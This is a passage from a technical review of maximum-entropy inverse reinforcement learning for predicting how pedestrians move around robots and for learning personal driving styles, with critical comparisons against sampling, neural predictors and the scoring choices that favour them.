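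The figure of 60% depends strongly on the set-up. Kuderer's dissertation describes a similar simulation that used recordings of people making way for the wheelchair itself while someone steered it by hand. In that simulation, an A* planner that always kept a distance of 0.3 metres was blocked about 15% of the time. The speeds in the table are not quite comparable, because the A* planner was limited to 0.5 m/s.

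Replaying recordings also favours the learned model. The recorded pedestrians had already made way for somebody, and they made way again in the simulation regardless of what the planner did, so a model that expects people to cooperate is right by design. Real pedestrians might not move aside for a robot that drives towards them, and Kuderer acknowledges that only experiments with a real robot can test the interaction.

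Kuderer therefore repeated the comparison with the wheelchair and two real pedestrians, with ten runs for each method. The A* planner drove toward the pedestrians until it reached the safety distance and stopped for an average of 2 seconds per run. The cooperative model moved aside early and never had to stop for long, much like a person steering the wheelchair by hand. It also accelerated less than the A* planner.

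Both experiments support planning with a model of how people respond. They don't show how much learning the model's weights helped, because hand-tuned weights in the same cooperative model might also have avoided the stops. They also don't compare ways of estimating the feature expectation.

### Unknown destinations

A robot in a public place does not know where people are going, although both the cross-validation and the wheelchair experiments supplied the goals. Weinrich, Volkhardt and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of Human Collision Avoidance Behavior by Lifelong Learning*, name this need for goals as a limitation of the 2012 method. Kretzschmar and colleagues describe a remedy based on Bayes' theorem. If a person has walked from A to B, the probability that she is heading for C is

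P(C | path) ∝ P(C) · exp(−cost of the path so far) · Z(B→C) / Z(A→C),

where P(C) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen her walk, and each Z is the partition function for all trajectories between the two points.

A mode approximation replaces each Z by exp(−cost of the best trajectory). The exponent then contains the extra cost of the walker's path so far, compared with the best direct route from A to C. Suppose the hall has two doors that are equally likely at first. If the extra cost is 0.2 for the left door and 2.2 for the right, the odds in favour of the left door are e² to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

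The error in this approximation is smaller when the routes to both doors leave her about the same freedom, because much of the missing volume then cancels. But the result also depends on the scale of the weights. If mode-based learning has made all the weights half as large as they should be, the cost difference shrinks from 2 to 1 and the probability of the left door drops to 73%. The robot then has to observe her for longer to reach the same confidence.

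### People respond differently to robots

A model that accurately predicts how people walk around one another can still fail to predict how they walk around a robot. Weinrich and colleagues report from their own experiments and earlier literature that people move differently around robots than around other people, and that their paths depend on the robot's appearance and behaviour. They conclude that the training data has to come from encounters with the robot itself.

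A robot meant to guide customers through a home improvement store recorded how people moved around it in an office hallway. It grouped these encounters by the person's relative position and velocity and by the nearby obstacles. For each group, it stored a map of where people were up to five seconds later. These maps predicted people's positions better than extending their current motion in a straight line, especially five seconds ahead. The robot can also keep updating the maps as people get used to it.

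In *Predicting actions to act predictably* (2016), Pfeiffer and colleagues tested a planner based on the Freiburg maximum entropy model on a robot that drove more than 4 kilometres in a public place. They found that models learned from encounters between people did not apply to encounters with the robot. Pedestrians paid it a lot of attention and liked to test whether it would brake. The Freiburg model has no feature for wanting to see a robot stop, so learning from recordings of people who step very close in front of one would lower the weight on closeness.

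Pfeiffer and colleagues trained their model on data from the robot's own sensors. This removes the mismatch but makes the data depend on how the robot drove. As Weinrich and colleagues point out, a robot that approaches people aggressively could learn that they always give way. In a model with a shared cost function, such recordings would look as if everyone had agreed that the robot's time matters more than their own. Better estimates of the feature expectation would not correct this, because the model would already match the recorded behaviour.

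### Learned costs and neural predictors

Many recent methods use neural networks to predict people's positions directly, without a cost function. Pfeiffer, Paolo and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-driven Model for Interaction-aware Pedestrian Motion Prediction in Object Cluttered Environments*, give four reasons for moving from maximum entropy models to such a network. Engineers have to design the features by hand, the number of pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of people, the model needs possible destinations, and training by sampling is slow. The objection about slow training applies much less to mode approximations.

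Their network receives a person's velocity, a map of the obstacles around her and the distance to the nearest pedestrian in each of 72 directions. It predicts her velocity for the next three seconds in ten steps, which took about 2.6 milliseconds per person on a laptop. They first trained it on about six hours of simulated crowds, then on real recordings from one of the two places that Pellegrini and colleagues had filmed, and tested it on the other. The average errors were:

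| Method | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Network with obstacles | 0.18 m |
| Network without obstacles | 0.19 m |
| Social forces, with known destinations | 0.67 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.68 m |

Pfeiffer and colleagues did not include a maximum entropy model, so their experiment doesn't show which approach is more accurate. The error of 0.18 metres can't be compared with the Freiburg results either, because those cover four seconds and use different training data. Both Freiburg methods outperformed social forces, but in this table social forces were barely more accurate than assuming that everyone keeps walking straight ahead. Kretzschmar and colleagues did not test that assumption in their cross-validation. It would probably do badly on the motion capture data, where people constantly had to avoid one another, but it could compete seriously with their methods at the hotel entrance.

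The results of newer comparisons depend heavily on how researchers score a model that makes several predictions. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) tests a planning-based method on the recordings by Pellegrini and colleagues and on three other scenes, and also reports results for a neural predictor called SingularTrajectory. In one scene, SingularTrajectory's average position error was 0.35 metres when only its best prediction counted, but 1.47 metres when the error was averaged over 20 predictions. The same change in scoring raised its final position error from 0.42 to 2.78 metres.

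Counting only the best of 20 predictions hides errors in the probabilities a model assigns to each class. Suppose a person passes a pillar on the right, and the model gave this a 10% chance. At least one of 20 random predictions will still be on the right 88% of the time, and that one determines the score. If the model had flattened the probabilities to 50–50, at least one prediction would almost certainly be on the right. The best-of-20 score can therefore reward the same distortion that mode matching introduces. Averaging over all predictions has the opposite bias, because it favours a model that always predicts the most common side. Scoring a model by the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the side people take avoids both problems, because this score is highest when the predicted probabilities are correct.

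The 2025 planning-based method builds its costs from marked obstacles, so its results are only indirect evidence about learned weights. Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a version of maximum entropy learning in which a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. Its method learns from the shape of the surroundings as well as people's movements. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses inverse reinforcement learning to predict where pedestrians will go. A neural cost function removes the need to design features by hand, but it lacks the short list of weights that let Kuderer teach a wheelchair two styles from a few demonstrations.

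## Learning personal driving styles

A car could learn a person's driving style from a few minutes of manual control, as the wheelchair did. Kuderer worked on this with Gulati and Burgard and described it in a 2015 conference paper and in the dissertation. Some passengers like brisk acceleration and others find it unpleasant. Tuning a planner by hand for each passenger is hard because the planner has many parameters, often with opposing effects.

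### Nine features for motorway driving

The cost function has nine features, each an integral over the duration of the manoeuvre:

| Group | Feature | Quantity integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Acceleration | Squared acceleration |
| Comfort | Lateral acceleration | Squared acceleration across the lane |
| Comfort | Jerk | Squared jerk |
| Comfort | Lateral jerk | Squared jerk across the lane |
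| Comfort | Curvature | Squared curvature of the path |
| Speed | Desired speed | Difference from the desired velocity |
| Lane | Lane position | Distance from the centre line of the desired lane |
| Distance | Closeness | 1/c², where c is the gap to the nearest car |
| Distance | Following distance | Shortfall from the desired gap to the car ahead |

Some of these features overlap, so their individual weights are hard to interpret. Sideways acceleration counts in two of them, so its multiplier is the sum of both weights, while braking receives only the weight on acceleration. If all weights are positive, the model can't describe a driver who minds braking more than cornering. Such drivers may be common. Wu and colleagues used separate features for the two directions. From cars driving freely through a roundabout, they learned a weight of 1 for acceleration along the road and 0.001 for sideways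 acceleration. They first divided each feature by its largest value in the data, but this can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

At a steady speed, the curvature feature is nearly redundant with the lateral acceleration feature, because curvature equals lateral acceleration divided by the square of the speed. If every recording were at 25 m/s, the curvature feature would be almost exactly the lateral acceleration feature divided by 25⁴, or about 390,000. More data at that speed would not determine how to divide the weight between them. Recordings at different speeds help, but the weight on curvature remains one of the least reliable.

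### Goals taken from the end of each recording

For pedestrians, the optimiser fixes the destination and varies the travel time. For cars, Kuderer fixes the travel time and lets the end point vary, because a driver on a motorway has no destination within the next ten seconds. The speed and lane features keep the end point reasonable, but they need a desired speed and a desired lane, which he takes from the end of the recording.

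This fixes the discrete choice before learning begins. Suppose a driver comes up behind a lorry and moves to the left lane. The program learns how quickly and smoothly she moves over, but not why she overtook instead of slowing down.

The same applies to speed. The weight on desired speed describes how eagerly the driver approaches a target speed, but the target itself has to come from elsewhere when the car drives alone. Kuderer suggests the speed limit, or a lower speed that the user finds comfortable. A habit of driving fast is therefore not part of the learned style. If the engineer cuts the recording while the driver is still accelerating, the program also treats a speed she was only passing through as her target.

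Kuderer also suggests a training session in which the car gives the driver instructions, such as "change to the left lane now". He proposes this to avoid selecting manoeuvres by hand, but it would also give the program the driver's goal directly.

### Recordings and results

For the dissertation, Kuderer recorded one driver in normal traffic on a US highway and selected 20 manoeuvres of about ten seconds each, including lane changes and changes of speed. The weights settled after about 30 updates.

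He illustrates the result with a move of two lanes to the left and an acceleration from 23 to 29 m/s. In both cases, the optimised trajectory resembled the recording more closely than the optimiser's starting spline did. This is an easy test, since that spline is only a rough guess. Kuderer found the fits imperfect because the manoeuvres varied and no set of weights made the recordings optimal. The dissertation does not report errors on manoeuvres held out from training.

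Kuderer concludes that the method can reproduce different driving styles, although the dissertation's recordings come from a single driver. A stricter test would learn weights for two drivers and check whether each driver's own weights predict their manoeuvres better than the other driver's weights do. If they don't, the differences between the weights do not reflect personal style.

Kuderer then used the learned cost function to control a car in a realistic simulation, replanning five times a second. When he raised the desired speed from 23 to 29 m/s, the car accelerated in the same way as the trajectory optimised in advance for this task, so replanning did not distort the learned style. However, the experiment tests the planner and provides no further evidence that the style was the driver's.

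Kuderer did not compare the single optimised trajectory with random sampling in the fits or the simulation, and did not ask passengers to rate the driving, although their comfort was the reason for learning a style.

### Why one trajectory is more plausible on a motorway

A pedestrian among other people usually has several good paths, and using only one misrepresents the average. A driver whose target lane is already fixed has fewer good paths. On a straight road without other cars nearby, every remaining feature except curvature is a convex function of the spline parameters. With positive weights, the cost then has essentially one minimum, which the optimiser can reach from almost any starting point. There is also no alternative class of trajectories whose probability the approximation could get wrong.

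Random deviations still inflate features such as jerk, as they do for pedestrians, but their effect on a lane change is limited. Suppose the car moves sideways by D metres in T seconds along the smoothest possible curve. Its integrated squared jerk is 720D²/T⁵, and its integrated distance from the new lane is DT/2. With a weight a on distance and b on jerk, the cost is

aDT/2 + 720bD²/T⁵,

which is lowest when T⁶ = 7200bD/a. The duration therefore depends only on the sixth root of the ratio between the weights. An error of 50% in this ratio changes the duration by just 7%.

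Suppose a driver takes 6 seconds to change lanes, and steering corrections or sensor noise double the recorded jerk. If the engineer fixes the weight on distance, the learned cost function produces a 5.2-second lane change, whose jerk matches the doubled value. On a lane 3.66 metres wide, this raises the peak sideways acceleration from 0.59 to 0.77 m/s². A passenger might notice the difference, but the car would still drive sensibly.

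Because of the sixth root, small differences in style also produce large differences in the weights. The ratio of the jerk weight to the distance weight differs by a factor of 11 between a driver who takes 4 seconds and one who takes 6. It is therefore safer to compare drivers by the trajectories their weights produce than by the weights.

### Lanes in place of homotopy classes

The dissertation also applies the two-stage model to cars. It replaces the homotopy classes with three options, which are staying in the lane, changing to the left and changing to the right. Kuderer notes that a lane change can involve further choices, such as which two cars to merge between.

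Each class has its own desired lane in the lane feature, so the optimiser minimises a slightly different cost in each. They are not homotopy classes in the strict sense, because on an empty road a car's path can slide from one lane to the next without touching anything. The planner optimises one trajectory per class in parallel and compares the classes using two choice features: the cost of the best trajectory, and a penalty that is 0 for staying in the lane and a constant for changing.

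Without the penalty, a car could switch back and forth whenever two lanes have nearly the same cost. Suppose the penalty equals 2 units of motion cost. The car then moves left only when the left lane's cost is lower by more than 2, and returns only when the right lane's cost is lower by more than 2. Small fluctuations in the predicted traffic no longer change the decision.

In one simulation, a slower car drove ahead of the learner's car in the same lane. The learner's car stayed behind as long as the slower car did not affect its planned trajectory. Once staying in the lane would have required braking, changing lanes had a lower cost, so the learner's car overtook. Moving back to the right had a very high cost during the manoeuvre and became viable again only afterwards.

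This natural-looking behaviour is only partly learned. The learning procedure covers the motion weights, but Kuderer does not describe fitting the penalty to recordings. Two people with the same motion weights would therefore overtake at the same moment, even if one prefers to stay behind lorries.

The model also differs from the pedestrian version in how it predicts other people's behavior. If it assumed that all drivers shared a cost function, the best joint plan behind a slow car might be for that car to move aside. Relying on this could be fatal, so Kuderer predicts that other cars keep their lane and speed. He acknowledges that safe use in practice would require detecting when they change lanes.

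### A comparison with sampling

Wu and colleagues used recordings from US roundabouts to compare their own sampling method with the single-trajectory method of the 2015 paper and the Gaussian expansion around each recording. For training, they used 80 of the 113 recordings in which a car drove through without interacting with others, and 150 of the 233 in which a car merged while another was already in the roundabout.

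| | Sampling | Single trajectory | Gaussian expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, free driving | 0.21 m | 0.29 m | 0.23 m |
| Position error, merging | 0.066 m | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| Free driving at a new location | 0.74 m | 0.89 m | 0.90 m |
| Merging at a new location | 0.072 m | 0.17 m | 0.16 m |
| Training time, free driving | 6 min | 30 h | 1 h |
| Training time, merging | 5 min | 21 h | 1.5 h |

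Sampling was the most accurate method in every row. If the spreads Wu and colleagues report are standard deviations, its advantage over the single trajectory at the familiar locations is about four standard errors in both kinds of driving, so it is probably not due to chance.

The single-trajectory method's errors also varied much more during merging, with a spread of 0.16 metres around the average of 0.14. A few very poor predictions may account for much of the gap. A merging driver can go first or give way, and an optimiser that converges on the wrong choice produces a large error. The sampling method generates candidates for both choices.

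Wu and colleagues also compared likelihoods, and sampling did much better. This comparison is weaker evidence because they calculated the likelihoods using trajectories from their own sampler, and because the result depends on the scale of the weights, which the single-trajectory method does not determine.

The training times probably reflect the implementation more than the method. With 80 recordings and 30 updates, the single-trajectory method needs 2,400 searches, so 30 hours would be 45 seconds per search. Kuderer's planner optimises its trajectories five times a second. At that rate, 2,400 searches would take 8 minutes. The planner starts from a good previous solution, but learning can also start each search from the result of the last update.

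The experiment shows that sampling can be more accurate for cars, but not whether it is better for motorway driving, where paths are straighter and goals clearer. It also did not test personal styles, because Wu and colleagues learned average weights for all drivers.

*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) already applies both approaches to driving. One is Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of the cost while adding random noise. The other is an optimisation-based method, which the paper presents as a convenient approximation to that sampling.

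### Passing or stopping at a yellow light

Yang and colleagues reused the single-trajectory approximation at traffic lights. A driver who sees a yellow light must pass or stop, so a separate classifier predicts this choice from the remaining yellow time, the car's speed and similar observations. The classifier was right 91% of the time, compared with 83% for a rule that predicts passing whenever the car can reach the junction in time.

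They then learned one set of weights for passing and another for stopping, each from 30 recorded trajectories. Separate weights are practical here because passing and stopping mean the same thing everywhere, unlike the ways around obstacles.

A single number λ between 0 and 1 represents a driver's personal style. The program multiplies the speed and stopping-position features by λ and the acceleration feature by 1 − λ. Setting λ = 0.5 gives the average driver's balance between progress and smoothness, while λ = 0.8 makes progress four times as important relative to smoothness as it is for the average driver. As a car approaches, the program tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best reproduces the car's movement so far.

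On 60 test trajectories, the average position error over the next three seconds was 0.85 metres, compared with 1.75 metres for a prediction of constant speed and direction. This baseline is weak for drivers who are about to brake or accelerate, because a steady acceleration of 1.2 m/s² is enough to produce its average error. Yang and colleagues did not compare the single trajectory with another estimator, so the classifier and the adjustment of λ may account for part of the improvement.

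### Personal weights and shared weights

The most direct evidence for learning separate weights for each driver comes from Huang and colleagues, who average over a list of candidate trajectories. They took 100 cars, half of which changed lanes, from recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. For each car, they learned weights from 35 five-second clips and tested them on another 15. For comparison, they learned one shared set of weights from 150 clips of 20 cars.

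The error is calculated from whichever of the three most probable candidates ends closest to the recorded final position. It averaged 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with shared weights. Neighbouring candidates differ by 1 m/s in final speed, and therefore by about 2.5 metres in final position, so both errors are comparable to the distance between neighbouring candidates.

A conventional traffic model had an error of 4.50 metres, and a constant-velocity model 4.99 metres. Both were at a disadvantage because they made only one prediction each, while the learned models were allowed three.

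The personal advantage may also be smaller than it seems. Huang and colleagues cut only 50 to 70 seconds of driving per car into 50 five-second clips. With one minute of driving, neighbouring clips start about 1.1 seconds apart and overlap by more than three quarters. Since the training clips were chosen at random, about nine in ten test clips have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Personal weights could therefore fit both the driver's habits and the traffic during that minute. Recordings of the same person on different days would separate the two.

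The gap also depends on whether the other cars' paths are recorded or forecast. In the main test, surrounding cars followed their recorded paths unless the learner's car got in their way. When Huang and colleagues replaced these paths with forecasts, the personal error rose to 2.32 metres, while the shared error stayed nearly the same at 2.72 metres. This smaller gap is more relevant to real driving, where a car has only forecasts.

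Their method learns from the choice of lane, because the list contains candidates in neighbouring lanes. For one driver who cared more about speed than comfort, the model predicted a change to the right with a probability of nearly 75%, and the driver made that change. For another who valued comfort, it predicted staying in the lane with a probability of 88%. Kuderer's procedure could not have learned such preferences, because it takes the lane from the recording.

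### Learned weights and an expert's tuning

Rosbach and colleagues learned the weights of a cost function with 12 features and compared them with weights that a planning expert had chosen by hand. They recorded manual driving in a prototype car on urban roads without moving traffic, and learned separate weights for straight and curvy segments.

When learning started from random weights, it reduced the average distance between the planner's best trajectory and the human drive by 73% on the straight segment and 43% on the curvy one. When it started from the expert's weights, the reductions were 22% and 4%, so the expert's weights had already come close to the human driver in curves. On both segments, the learned weights also gave more consistent results from one planning cycle to the next.

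Even a small improvement over an expert's tuning is useful if a car has to adapt to thousands of owners who cannot tune a planner themselves. Rosbach and colleagues compared kinds of road rather than drivers, so they did not test adaptation to individual drivers. Straights and curves needed different weights, which suggests that one set of weights may not capture a person's style everywhere.

Learning from selected manoeuvres also creates work for the engineer. *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) avoids this work by learning how much each driver deviates from four requirements: staying near the centre of the lane, keeping a certain speed, limiting acceleration and keeping a safe distance. It models the deviations as Gaussian. In the simplest case, the weight on a requirement is the inverse of the variance,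 so a driver who typically strays 0.2 metres from the centre gets a weight of 25, and one who strays 0.5 metres gets 4.

This method learns from the deviations that bias a single-trajectory method, and these deviations also determine the scale. It starts from typical values and adapts to the driver as recordings accumulate. In simulated driving, the parameters differed recognisably between five people. The planner always keeps its safety constraints, so it does not imitate speeding or dangerous manoeuvres.

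### Methods in 2026

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) still uses maximum entropy learning with lists of candidate movements. It replaces each recorded movement with the closest candidate and learns non-negative weights that make these candidates probable.

Other researchers avoid the repeated planning that inverse reinforcement learning often needs. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains a network to rank the places a car can reach, using expert driving, collision risk and departures from the road as direct training signals. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network by imitation and describe a person's style as a single continuous value, which they learn from comparisons between pairs of drives. To save human effort, they wrote rules that make some of these comparisons automatically. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026)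 provides a dataset of individual drivers, a way to score driving styles and a method for adapting an existing driving network to one driver.

None of these methods learns by matching the features of a single optimised trajectory. Research on personal driving has largely turned to methods that score many alternatives or do without an explicit list of weights. Single-trajectory matching may still be used, particularly by companies that already have a trajectory optimiser and want to tune its weights.

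### Whether people want their own style

All methods that learn from manual driving assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu identifies the underlying assumption that demonstrations represent optimal driving. A commuter who brakes late because she is distracted gives the program a poor example of how she wants to be driven. Computing feature expectations exactly would not help, because the program would then reproduce her late braking more faithfully.

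*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier studies have not confirmed that drivers prefer their own style. It also criticises the usual practice of scoring a personalised system by how well it mimics manual driving, without having the driver try it. Its system learns from the driver's interventions during automated driving and updates the speed for that stretch of road. Because this feedback is about the automated ride, it can show that a driver wants the car to take a bend more slowly than she would.

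In *Drive My Way* (2026), people rated generated trajectories from 0 to 10 for perceived safety, for comfort and efficiency, and for how well they followed a style instruction. The personalised model scored better than two other driving models. Such ratings are easier to organise than test rides, but the raters do not feel the acceleration and jerk that make up much of the cost in Kuderer's model.

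To test directly whether people prefer their own driving style, researchers could have them ride with their own learned weights, another driver's weights and shared weights, without telling them which is which. If people don't prefer their own, estimating those weights more accurately will not make the ride more comfortable.
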